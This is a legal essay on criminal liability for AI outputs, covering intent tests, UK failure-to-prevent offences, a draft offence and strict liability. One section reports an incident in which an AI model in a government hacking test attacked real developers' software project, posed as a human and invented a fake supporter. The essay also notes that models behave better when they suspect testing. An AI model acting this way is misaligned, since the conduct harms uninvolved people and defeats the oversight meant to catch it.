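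The Australian case *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) illustrates the kind of evidence involved. A college enrolled students on courses that left them owing money to the government. As safeguards, it phoned new students to check on them and, before their debts arose, withdrew those who had never taken part. After the college dropped both safeguards, enrolments of unsuitable students rose, and the courts found that it had acted unconscionably. This was a civil consumer protection case, but the change to the enrolment system revealed a good deal about the college's priorities.

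In the investor example, it is easy to show under Bant's approach that the company intended to win investments, because it set the system up to do that. It is harder to show that the company knew the statements were false. The system did not need to lie to work, so adopting it does not show that the company knew it would lie. If investors complained for a year and the company left the system running as before, a court could reasonably treat the lies as part of the company's practice. The company might then be guilty over the later false statements but not over those made in the first week.

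That result seems fair, but the main difficulty is that systems often do things nobody wants. A hospital whose rota leaves patients waiting on trolleys, for example, does not intend them to wait. To tell a purpose from a defect, a court would have to look at whether anyone noticed the problem and what they did about it, so it would again be relying on what people knew. The difficulty is greater for an AI system that learns from experience, because the company chooses what to reward and often discovers only later what behaviour it has encouraged.

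### Control and acceptance in Dutch law

Dutch courts can convict people of acts that someone else carried out, under a doctrine called functional perpetration. It goes back to a 1954 case about a trader whose employee had filled in false forms to export iron wire. The Dutch Supreme Court held that the trader could be the perpetrator only if he had the power to decide whether such acts took place, and accepted them or usually accepted acts of that kind.

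In 2003, in a case about slurry spread on farmland, the same court explained when a company counts as the perpetrator. The basic test is whether it is reasonable to attribute the conduct to the company. That may be so if:

- someone who works for the company did it;
- it was part of the company's normal business;
- it was useful to the business; or
- the company could decide whether it happened, and accepted it.

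Failing to take reasonable care to prevent the conduct can count as accepting it.

These factors are guides, so the lack of a human author does not necessarily prevent a court from attributing the conduct to the company. In the investor example, writing to investors is part of the company's normal business, the false statements are useful to it, and it could have stopped them. A Dutch court could plausibly treat the emails as the company's own act.

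Functional perpetration attributes only the conduct to the company, however. If the offence requires intent, the prosecution must prove it separately, for instance from an employee's intent or the company's policy. This is sometimes easier under Dutch law than under English law, because Dutch law counts consciously accepting a considerable chance of the result as intent. But somebody still has to be conscious of that chance, and in the investor example nobody is. The doctrine therefore solves only the easier problem of attributing the statements to the company, which the Law Commission was willing to assume anyway.

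### Testing what a system intended or knew

The employee and extended-mind proposals both need a way to establish the system's state of mind. Abbott and Sarch suggested looking at how the system behaves, and computer scientists have tried to make that precise. In *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022), Hal Ashton proposes that an algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can detect whether the result has happened, foresees that its action may cause the result, and aims to bring that result about. Ashton also defines intent for results that are a means to something else and for side effects that are almost certain.

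Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed a counterfactual test for whether a system "aims" at an outcome, and Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed it further in 2024. Suppose the outcome would happen to the same extent whatever the system did. If some other action would then have been at least as good from the system's point of view, the system chose its actual action in order to bring about the outcome.

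Suppose the system in the investor example gets a reward of £1,000 for each signed agreement. A false email produces an agreement 6% of the time and an honest one 4% of the time:

- false email: 0.06 × £1,000 = £60
- honest email: 0.04 × £1,000 = £40

The system sends the false email. If the honest email also produced an agreement 6% of the time, each email would be worth £60, and the system would have no reason to prefer the false one. It was therefore lying to get agreements. If it had sent the wrong figure only because of a typing error in the accounts, it would have kept sending it even when that brought no extra agreements.

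Knowledge needs a different test. In a 2023 paper on AI deception, Ward and colleagues propose, roughly, that a system believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would have acted differently after observing that the statement was false. An investigator could run copies of the system, tell some that the company made a loss and others that it made a profit, and compare what they do.

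This can fail if the system lies regardless of the facts. If it always claims a £40m profit, it will write the same email whatever the investigator tells it, so the emails cannot show what it believes. The investigator would need another task in which the true profit affects the system's output, such as preparing the company's tax return. Even then, the result would show only that the system uses the information in that task, not that the information played any part in writing the emails.

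### Looking to the programmer instead

The Singapore Court of Appeal avoided these problems in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) by asking what the programmer knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of market prices. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when market data was unavailable. The program then sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued.

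Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 must have known about it. Computers had made the contracts, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority looked at Boonen's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, and found that he had not known of any such mistake. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

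This was a civil case, and the majority's approach suited B2C2's software, which was deterministic and did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The trial judge had left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. In the investor example, nobody wrote an instruction to lie, so looking at the programmer's mind would not help the prosecutor.

### The attack on a real software project

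In July 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network built for the purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

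In the worst run, the permitted methods failed. The model found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to plant malicious code in a project there. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the project belonged to developers with no connection to the test. The model submitted the code and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the model then created a second false identity to vouch for the code. The maintainers rejected the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

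A human tester who attacked the maintainers as Mythos 5 did could be charged with attempted computer misuse. The obvious defence would be that the tester believed the maintainers were part of the exercise and that the attack was therefore authorised. In English law, an honest belief of that kind can be a defence even if it is unreasonable. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the test, so under the employee or extended-mind proposal a court would have to decide whether it believed they were part of the test.

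*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how the model responded to evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its earlier work so that it can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of such evidence. They then either let the model continue, with simulated websites and tools, or asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

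After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often knew that its target was real, if knowing means giving the right answer when asked. The attack rate provides no sign that it knew in the sense of acting differently because of the fact. But an unchanged attack rate does not show ignorance, because a burglar can learn that someone is at home and break in anyway. The rate is consistent with a system that has the information and gives it no weight, or with one that can produce the information when asked but does not use it when choosing its next step. In a human defendant, the first would be knowledge. The second is closer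 to never having thought about the fact, which is often a defence to a crime of recklessness.

Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues tested several models and found that they explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Bot Mutiny summarises Anthropic's own replays, in which Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time when restarted from early points in the run, but only 13% of the time after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, editing the record to show that the model was dealing with real developers raised the share of replays in which it stopped by itself only from 2% to 5%. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up.

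The model's justifications are harder to explain as inattention. When the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, the model often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them most. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

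That resembles wilful blindness, but a court would need proof that the model deliberately avoided the truth. The researchers accept that their evidence about causes is indirect, comes only from cybersecurity tasks, and relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. With a human suspect, a jury could at least draw on its own experience of how people make excuses.

Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It had not seen such manipulation of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. It judged the overreach somewhat less serious than in another case, because the model had tried permitted methods first and mistaken instructions made success within the rules "very difficult, if not impossible". Anthropic's newer models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. AISI cautions that newer models also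 mention more often that they may be under evaluation, so they may behave better when they suspect a test.

"Dishonesty" has a narrower meaning in English criminal law. A jury first decides what the defendant actually knew or believed, and then whether ordinary people would call the conduct dishonest. The fake accounts are the strongest evidence of what the model knew. Whatever Mythos 5 "believed" about the maintainers, it had created the supposedly independent supporter itself, and the trick depended on the maintainers not realising this. A prosecutor could argue more convincingly that the model knew the supporter wasn't independent than that it knew its victims were real.

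It would still be unclear whose employee the model was. AISI gave it the task and internet access, while Anthropic trained it and could modify it. Both presumably benefited from the evaluation. Under Diamantis's test, either could count as the employer, and AISI seems the more natural choice, even if the fault lay mainly in Anthropic's training.

### Criminal liability or damages?

A similar incident prompted a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. An OpenAI model had exploited unknown software flaws to obtain secret information from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever deploys a model should answer for its actions as their own. OpenAI would be liable as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself. Where an offence depends on intent, a court would look for intent in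 the AI system, even if nobody at the company had any. The proposal covers companies as well as individuals who run a model on their own computer.

The author argues that the party best able to prevent harm should bear its full cost. A company would then invest in safeguards that work instead of procedures that make it look blameless. One supporter added that a negligence rule can discourage companies from testing their models, since a worrying result might later become evidence against them.

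Several commenters thought treating the AI system as the company's employee or as part of its mind suited civil law much better than criminal law. If a dog bites someone, the owner should pay for the stitches, but one commenter called it "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Farmers pay for the damage when their animals wander into a neighbour's field, but they aren't guilty of trespass. The author replied that an AI system is more like an employee than a dog. Another commenter answered that even then, American prosecutors would rarely charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee. The employee could go to prison or lose the job, though, and neither threat applies to a model.

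Another critic argued that no one would ever be convicted under the proposal, because it depends on the intent of AI systems, which "don't have mental states". The author suggested looking for evidence of intent in the model's written reasoning, its internal activity or simply its behaviour. The Mythos 5 experiments show that this is possible but that the three kinds of evidence may conflict. A company might also keep no record of its models' reasoning if prosecutors could use it to prove intent.

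Critics repeatedly asked for a case in which existing remedies were too weak and criminal liability of this kind would help. One reply described a model that steals a competitor's research, but the competitor could already sue. The investor example is a better answer, because thousands of people might each lose too little to bring a claim. Even there, a regulator with power to impose fines and order compensation could achieve much of what criminal liability would.

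Weigend would accept criminal liability only where a company controls the AI system and benefits from it, and someone at the company was at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling it. Weigend would set out these conditions in a separate statute. Weigend argues that liability like that for staff would give companies a strong incentive to train and monitor their systems, and that without it they might replace people with machines to escape prosecution. But unlimited liability, Weigend also argues, would discourage useful technology and punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

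Under Weigend's rule, prosecutors in the investor example would need to show that proper testing or supervision could have prevented the false statements. As with Abbott and Sarch's Responsible Person, the prosecutors would not need to prove what the system knew or intended.

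## Making it a crime to fail to prevent unlawful output

British law already applies a rule similar to Weigend's to some crimes by human staff. Under three Acts, a company is guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, helps with tax evasion or commits fraud, unless the company proves it had proper procedures to prevent the crime. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director or manager knew about the crime.

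### How the three offences work

Parliament began with bribery. Suppose a manufacturer hires a local agent to sell radios to a foreign army, and the agent bribes a general to win the contract. Under section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, the prosecution must prove that:

1. the agent committed bribery;
2. the agent was performing services for the manufacturer; and
3. the agent meant to win business, or some business advantage, for the manufacturer.

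The manufacturer is then guilty unless it proves it had "adequate procedures" designed to stop people like the agent from paying bribes. Prosecutors do not have to charge the agent, but they must prove the agent's guilt.

Sections 45 and 46 of the *Criminal Finances Act 2017* are more complicated because they concern help with another person's crime. If an accountant knowingly helps a client to hide income from the tax authorities, the client commits one offence and the accountant another. The accountancy firm commits a third if it did not have reasonable procedures to stop its staff from giving such help, even if the accountant did not mean to benefit the firm. Section 45 covers British taxes, and section 46 covers foreign ones if the firm or the conduct has a link to the UK and the conduct would be criminal in both countries.

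The fraud offence, in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, took effect on 1 September 2025. The person who commits the fraud must intend to benefit the company, or the clients they serve on its behalf, but this need not be their main motive, and the company need not gain anything. The Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), the official guidance on the offence, includes the example of a salesperson who misleads customers to earn more commission. Because the commission depends on the company's sales, a court can infer that the salesperson also intended to benefit the company.

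| | Bribery | Tax evasion | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying offence | Bribing someone, including a foreign official | Criminally helping someone else to evade tax | A listed fraud offence, or being an accessory to one |
| Associated person | Anyone performing services for the company or on its behalf | An employee, an agent or anyone else performing such services | An employee, an agent, a subsidiary or anyone else performing such services |
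| Intended benefit | Business or a business advantage for the company | None needed | Any direct or indirect benefit to the company or to the clients served on its behalf |
| Size of company | Any | Any | Large only |
| Defence | Adequate procedures | Reasonable procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none | Reasonable procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none |
| Who must prove the defence | The company | The company | The company |

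A company is "large" if it met at least two of three conditions in the financial year before the fraud: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. For a parent company, the figures cover the whole group. The penalty under all three Acts is a fine.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* describes section 199 as a strict liability offence. Liability is strict for the company, whose own state of mind is irrelevant, but the person who commits the underlying fraud must have acted dishonestly.

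### The six principles

Each Act provides for official guidance on prevention. The Home Office's guidance on fraud is built around six principles:

1. Top-level commitment: directors and senior managers should refuse profits that depend on fraud, and should give named people the responsibility and the budget to prevent it.
2. Risk assessment: the organisation should work out who could commit fraud on its behalf and how, write this down and keep it up to date.
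3. Proportionate procedures: its controls should match the risk, and also the amount of control it has over the people concerned.
4. Due diligence: it should check the people and firms that act for it, and any business it plans to buy.
5. Communication: it should train its staff and give them a safe way to report concerns.
6. Monitoring and review: it should look for fraud, investigate suspicions and change controls that are not working.

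AI appears in the guidance both as a possible opportunity for fraud and as a possible means of detecting it.

Courts will take the principles into account, but they are only advisory. A company that does something different may still have acted reasonably. Following the guidance strictly does not guarantee acquittal if the company ignored a risk specific to its business. The Home Office warns that it will "rarely be considered reasonable" to have made no risk assessment. It also advises a company that leaves a known risk uncontrolled to record the decision and who authorised it.

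The company only has to show that its defence is more likely than not to be true (the balance of probabilities), while the prosecution must prove the underlying fraud beyond reasonable doubt.

### Few cases and fewer trials

Most companies accused of failing to prevent bribery have settled. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors charge the company but suspend the case while it pays a penalty and keeps to terms that a judge has approved. If it complies, it avoids a conviction. EMM Legal's *Failure to prevent fraud* names Standard Bank and Rolls-Royce as early failure-to-prevent cases, and both ended this way. The gambling company Entain reached a similar agreement in 2023, admitting four counts over its former Turkish business, according to the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement (“DPA”) Tracker*.

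A recent example is Ultra Electronics, a defence supplier that used intermediaries to pursue public contracts in Oman and Algeria. Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* (2026) says that the company reported its suspicions to the Serious Fraud Office in 2018. On 1 May 2026, a judge approved an agreement under which it will pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, and report on its compliance programme for three years. Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026) notes that this was the office's first such agreement in five years.

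Convictions are rarer. Glencore, a commodities trader, pleaded guilty in 2022 to both bribery and failing to prevent it. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that had argued it did not need elaborate rules to tell its staff not to pay bribes. The firm was dormant by then, so the judge imposed no penalty. The Crown Prosecution Service brought that case. In June 2025 the Serious Fraud Office announced a charge against United Insurance Brokers, which would be the office's first failure-to-prevent-bribery charge to reach a jury if the company contests it, according to Mondaq's *SFO update* (2025).

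The tax offence has produced even less. Mayer Brown (2025) describes a "landmark" prosecution of Bennett Verby Ltd under section 45, over an alleged fraud involving research tax credits. The trial is provisionally set for September 2027, ten years after the offence took effect.

Nobody had publicly used the fraud offence by August 2026, when Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) reviewed the offence's first year. The firm is not surprised, because large fraud investigations take years. It also expects prosecutors to find the senior-manager rule easier to use in many cases, because that rule covers every offence and does not require an intention to benefit the company. The fraud offence appeals to companies partly because they can settle it by deferred prosecution agreement, which is not possible for many other crimes.

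This record is a poor guide to what a jury would accept as reasonable procedures. It is also a poor guide to how well prosecutors can prove the underlying crime, which is the hardest part to prove when the case concerns an AI output. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) points out that a company agreeing in a settlement that a bribe took place is very different from prosecutors proving every element of the bribery to a jury.

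### Why the fraud offence does not cover the investor example

In one Home Office example, which is close to the investor example, an accounting department deliberately overstates a large company's profits to attract investment. The company could be guilty of failing to prevent fraud, even if nobody invests. If an AI system did the department's work and inflated the profits without anyone knowing, investors would receive the same false figures, but the prosecutor would have no case.

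One difficulty is that section 199 requires an associated person, and the system is not a person in law, even though it performs a service on the company's behalf as a human press officer would.

The developer of the system is a legal person, but the Home Office explains that supplying goods or services to a company does not make the supplier an associated person. The supplier must act for the company or on its behalf. An outside agency hired to run the company's investor relations would qualify, but the agency would have to commit fraud itself, which requires dishonesty. If the agency's own AI system wrote the emails and nobody read them, the agency would be no more dishonest than the company.

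Changing "person" to "person or AI system" would not be enough either, because fraud still requires dishonesty and knowledge, and section 199 adds an intention to benefit the company or its clients. In the investor example, nobody at the company knew that the statements were false. Parliament no longer requires the guilty person to be near the top of the company, but the prosecutor must still prove that someone committed fraud.

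The list of fraud offences does not include section 89 of the Financial Services Act, which makes it a crime to recklessly make false statements to investors. If an executive recklessly puts an unreliable system in charge of investor emails, the prosecutor must therefore prove dishonesty as well before section 199 can apply. Ministers could perhaps add section 89 to the list, because they have power to add offences that involve dishonesty or resemble those already there, but they could not add the offence of encouraging murder without a new Act.

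Section 199 would not cover the attack example even if murder were on the list. The killer is a guilty human, but he is the developer's customer and performs no services for it. The chatbot, which acts on the developer's behalf, is not a person.

### When an employee uses AI to deceive

Section 199 applies as usual when a dishonest employee uses an AI system as a tool. The junior analyst who secretly tells the system to inflate the profit figures falls outside the senior-manager rule, but section 199 covers the analyst as an employee. If the analyst meant to help the company win investment, the company is guilty of failing to prevent fraud unless it had reasonable prevention procedures.

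WilmerHale imagines a subtler case. A listed company uses AI to draft an announcement, which states that a project has become a profitable contract. The finance director knows nobody has signed the contract yet but approves the announcement to raise the share price, assuming they can blame the software if anyone complains. WilmerHale considers it largely irrelevant that AI wrote the draft, because the company adopted the statement by publishing it.

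The software may even make the director's dishonesty easier to prove, because investigators could read the director's prompts. Those prompts might ask for "a positive investor update" without telling the system to lie. WilmerHale cites experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues to explain why people may be more comfortable giving a vague instruction like this than asking outright for a falsehood.

A reviewer who approves AI-written statements without checking them is harder to convict. WilmerHale suggests that someone who understands the limits of AI and sees a real risk that a statement is misleading may count as knowing that it might be untrue. That seems right, but the prosecution must also prove dishonesty, and most people would call an employee who skims 200 emails in a morning careless rather than dishonest.

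Section 199 therefore creates an awkward incentive for companies not to have anyone read their AI systems' emails before sending them. The reader might turn out to be dishonest, and the company might have to answer for that person's fraud. Sending the emails unread avoids this risk, although other laws may still require the company to check them.

### A draft offence for AI outputs

Parliament could deal with these problems by creating a separate offence for AI systems. The illustrative draft below adapts section 199. It differs from the chatbot amendments debated in the House of Lords, which concern the supply of the chatbot itself.

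1. An organisation commits an offence if an AI system performing services for it, or on its behalf, produces content that meets the conduct element of a listed offence.
2. This applies only if a reasonable person with the information available to the system would have realised what made the content unlawful, for example that it was false or that it would encourage a crime.
3. It does not matter whether anyone intended the content, or whether the organisation benefited from it.
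4. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such content, or that it was reasonable to have none.
5. If a developer hosts a system for a deployer, the system performs services for both, and each answers for its own procedures.

Suppose the list includes fraud, misleading investors and encouraging or assisting murder.

**The system in place of the associated person.** In the investor example, the system writes to investors on the deployer's behalf. In the attack example, the chatbot provides the developer's service to the public, much as a human adviser on a helpline would. Both fall within the first clause. A model that a stranger downloads and runs at home does not, because it no longer performs services for the developer. This protects developers from liability for systems they cannot monitor, but it also protects a developer that releases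 a dangerous model without safeguards. Parliament would need a different rule for the decision to release such a model, because the developer makes it before there is any unlawful output.

The offence would be far too wide if it required only the conduct element. An AI system that copies a wrong profit figure from the company's accounts makes a false statement, which is the conduct element of fraud, but even a careful human would have done the same. The second clause, the reasonable person test, excludes this case. It does not exclude the investor example, where the accounts showed a loss and a reasonable person who could see them would have known that the emails were false.

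The same clause is useful in the attack example. The man told the chatbot that he planned to kill people at his former workplace, so a reasonable person reading the conversation would have realised that the replies would encourage him. If he had not mentioned his plan and had just asked what time the building was busiest, answering him would not be an offence. The court would not have to decide whether the chatbot understood anything.

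"Available to the system" should include information that the system could have looked up during its task. Otherwise a company could avoid liability by keeping its accounts in a separate folder that the system would not normally open. This definition raises the same difficulty as corporate knowledge, because a system with internet access could look up almost anything. A court would have to ask what a reasonable person doing the task would have checked.

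The clause would still cover some simple mistakes. If a system reads the right figure and prints the wrong one, a reasonable person would have noticed, so the company would need to rely on its defence. An honest clerk who made the same mistake would commit no crime, and neither would the clerk's employer. The draft therefore treats a company more harshly for its software's mistakes than for its staff's, unless courts accept that procedures can be reasonable even if they let an occasional mistake through.

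The offence need not require that the company benefit from the unlawful output. A benefit requirement would be met in the investor example, at least if a court looked at the effect of the statements rather than anyone's intention, because the statements bring in money. But it could exclude the attack example, which is the more serious of the two. The developer may earn a subscription fee from the killer, but it gains nothing from the murders, and it would be odd for the outcome to depend on whether he was using the free version. The tax offence already works without a benefit requirement. However, without one, a company could be charged when criminals hijack its customer service system to cheat customers, and it would have to show that it had taken reasonable precautions against hijacking.

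**Developer and deployer.** The Home Office advises that what is reasonable depends on how closely an organisation can supervise those acting for it. The fifth clause applies the same idea to AI. In the investor example, the deployer gave the system access to the accounts, rewarded it for signed agreements and decided that nobody would read its emails. The deployer should therefore have taken most of the precautions. If a separate developer hosted the model and knew that it tended to lie when rewarded for sales, the developer should have tried to correct this, or at least warned the deployer.

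In the attack example, the same company develops and deploys the chatbot. If a furniture shop had put that chatbot on its website under its own brand, it could not have retrained the model, but it could have chosen a reputable developer and restricted the chatbot to questions about furniture. The developer would remain responsible for safeguards that the shop had no power to change. Each company would probably blame the other, but neither company's defence could succeed unless it proved that its own precautions were reasonable. Abbott and Sarch's single Responsible Person would avoid this dispute, but it would sometimes mean convicting the company with less control.

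The draft sets no minimum company size. Under the section 199 test, an AI company with 40 employees, £50 million in turnover and £10 million in assets would not be "large", even if it had millions of users, because it meets only one of the three conditions. Courts could allow for a company's limited resources when deciding which procedures were reasonable.

The company in the investor example would struggle to rely on the defence of reasonable procedures. If one email in 50 contains an invented figure, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Checking 200 emails against the accounts would take perhaps a few days, so a company that never did it could hardly call its procedures reasonable.

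The developer in the attack example has a better case because it trained the chatbot to refuse and tested it in long conversations. The result would depend on what the developer did after learning that the safeguards sometimes failed. A serious attempt to fix the weakness would support the defence even if it did not succeed, but the developer would need a good explanation for releasing the chatbot unchanged.

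The defence also encourages testing, because a company that has not tested its system will find it very hard to prove that its procedures were reasonable. If liability depended instead on what staff knew, a company might prefer not to look for problems. Even under the draft, a company has reason to fear a bad test result that it does not intend to act on.

### Objections to the draft

The defence might reward paperwork more than prevention, because a company can write an impressive safety policy and then ignore it. In its guidance on fraud, the Home Office warns that a ban from senior managers is not enough if middle managers help junior staff to get round it, and recommends that people who did not write the prevention plan should test it. Clifford Chance similarly advises companies to ask whether they have tested their controls in practice, "rather than merely documented" them. Judges have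 also considered what companies did in practice. Macfarlanes' *Taking flight* quotes the judge who approved a settlement over bribery at an aircraft contractor and found that the company "had made negligible efforts to educate staff".

An AI system's safeguards may be easier to check than a company's training of its staff. Investigators can give the same conversation to 1,000 copies of a chatbot and count how often it encourages the attacker, whereas they cannot rerun a salesperson's meeting. They need the original model and the records of its inputs, and both might have disappeared after an investigation as long as the one into Ultra Electronics. The offence would therefore need an accompanying duty to preserve them. The test could still mislead, because a model may behave better when it detects that someone is testing it.

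Another objection is that nobody yet knows which safeguards would count as reasonable. Accountants have had centuries to learn how to prevent false accounting, but a safeguard for chatbots may be out of date within months. Official guidance changes slowly. According to the Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024), the government published its fraud guidance ten months before the offence took effect, and the first update, in October 2025, only corrected a term. Even up-to-date guidance would not remove the uncertainty. Slaughter and May's *Countdown to Compliance* warns that companies that depart from the fraud guidance's specific recommendations will need evidence to explain why. A small developer might copy a large competitor's safeguards, even if they suit its own system badly, or withdraw a useful product.

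Part of the reply is that the court must judge the procedures as they stood when the unlawful output occurred, so a developer would not become guilty if someone invented a better safeguard a year later. Gross negligence manslaughter also depends on a flexible standard, and people can go to prison for it. But it requires very bad conduct, whereas under the draft a company could be guilty after falling only slightly short of what was reasonable. Until courts or regulators have settled some basic expectations, it would be fairer to convict only companies that fell *well* short of what was reasonable.

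The reversed burden of proof is harder to defend. A jury that thinks guilt and innocence equally likely must normally acquit, but under the draft, a jury that thought the company's procedures were as likely to be reasonable as not would have to convict. Section 199 has the same rule, but it requires the prosecution to prove first that somebody committed fraud. Under the draft, the prosecution need only prove an unlawful output that a reasonable person would have recognised, so the verdict depends much more on what the company can prove.

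Supporters would answer that the company faces only a fine, and that it holds the test results, the system's instructions and the records of its decisions, while a prosecutor starts with little more than the output. These are good reasons to make the company produce evidence, but not necessarily to convict it when the jury is unsure whether the defence is made out. In the English case *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords upheld a reversed burden for a drink-driving offence, but in a terrorism case it read a similar provision as requiring the defendant only to raise the issue with some evidence. The prosecution then had to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. That compromise would suit the draft, particularly while the standard of reasonableness is unsettled.

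The public also learns from a conviction what the offender did wrong, so the label should be accurate. The senior-manager rule allows a company to be convicted of bribery even if its board tried to stop the bribe. If such a company deserves conviction at all, "failing to prevent bribery" is a fairer label.

For AI outputs, though, the label "failing to prevent fraud" could mislead because it implies that somebody committed fraud, and in the investor example nobody did. "Failing to prevent unlawful output" avoids this problem, but it is so general that it could cover both a misleading email and the encouragement of a double murder. Parliament could require each conviction to name the kind of content, such as "failing to prevent output encouraging murder", as long as it was clear that the company itself had not encouraged the murder.

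Under the draft, the company's real wrong is running a dangerous system without proper care. Health and safety law already punishes similar conduct. British employers must do what is reasonably practicable to protect the public from the risks of their work, and an employer on trial must prove that it did so. A factory owner can be guilty of exposing passers-by to a badly maintained boiler before anyone is hurt. If Parliament treated AI systems the same way, prosecutors could act as soon as they had evidence that a developer was running a chatbot without reasonable safeguards, without waiting for it to encourage a killer.

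## Strict liability for supplying a system that produces unlawful output

If supplying an AI system that produces unlawful output were a strict liability offence, a prosecutor would have to prove only the supply and the output, not what any employee knew or what the system "intended". Taking care would be no defence, whereas under health and safety law a factory owner whose boiler explodes has a defence if they did everything reasonably practicable to keep it safe. The House of Lords voted for a supply offence of roughly this kind in March 2026, and Florida's attorney general proposed something similar in September.

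### Strict and absolute liability

A strict liability offence requires no fault for at least one of its elements. In *Callow v Tillstone* (1900), a vet examined a carcass at a butcher's request and certified the meat as sound. The meat was unsound, and the butcher was guilty of putting it on sale even though he had relied on an expert. The vet had been careless, but he was not guilty as an accomplice because an accomplice must know the essential facts.

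Many modern statutes that impose strict liability also provide a due-diligence defence. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a butcher can avoid conviction by proving that he took all reasonable precautions. Tesco relied on a similar defence when it was prosecuted over its washing powder. The draft offence of failing to prevent unlawful output also includes one.

Absolute liability is harsher still, because even a complete lack of control over what happened is no defence. In 1933 an English court upheld a Frenchwoman's conviction for being in the United Kingdom without permission, although Irish police had deported her there and handed her to the British police. Absolute liability offences are very rare.

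In Canada, a "strict liability" offence has come with a due-diligence defence since *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), and Canadian lawyers would call the butcher's offence an absolute liability offence. The difference matters because Canada's Supreme Court held in 1985 that a legislature may not combine absolute liability with imprisonment, a limit that English law does not have.

### The presumption that crimes need fault

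The leading case on the presumption that Parliament meant to require fault is *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, let rooms in a farmhouse near Oxford and seldom went there. Her tenants smoked cannabis, and magistrates convicted her of being concerned in managing premises used for smoking it. The House of Lords quashed the conviction because she had not known about the smoking. Lord Reid distinguished minor regulatory offences, such as selling bad meat, from offences that bring real disgrace, for which judges should be much more reluctant to allow conviction without proof of fault.

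In *Gammon v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1984), the Privy Council set out when a statute can displace the presumption of mens rea. The statute must do so expressly or by necessary implication, and deal with a matter of social concern, such as public safety. Strict liability must also help to achieve the statute's purpose by making people more careful. Part of a building under construction had collapsed after the builders departed from the approved plans. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the builders knew the departure was material, although the offence carried up to three years in prison.

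An offence of supplying a dangerous chatbot would certainly concern public safety. It is less certain that strict liability would make developers more careful, and a long maximum sentence would be a reason to require fault. Parliament could settle whether fault is required by using clear words, even if the maximum sentence were long. In *R v G* (2008), the House of Lords upheld strict liability as to the victim's age for an offence that carries life imprisonment.

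### Strict liability for publishing

English law already applies strict liability to some publications. Under the Contempt of Court Act 1981, a publisher can be in contempt if a publication creates a substantial risk of seriously prejudicing active legal proceedings, whatever the publisher intended. In 2011 the High Court found two newspapers in contempt because, during a man's murder trial, their websites had shown a photograph of him holding a gun. Each website had carried the photograph for less than a day.

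Suppose a news site lets an AI system write and post its court reports, and one of them reveals a defendant's previous convictions during the trial. The company could be in contempt even if no employee had read the report. A publisher has a defence if it took all reasonable care and had no reason to suspect that proceedings were active, but that defence would not help a company that set the system to report on trials. Only a distributor, such as a newsagent, can rely on not knowing what the publication contained.

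The rule applies only to publications addressed to the public or a section of it. It would probably not cover a chatbot that reveals the same convictions to one juror in a private conversation, though the harm to the trial could be greater.

### Responsible officers in American law

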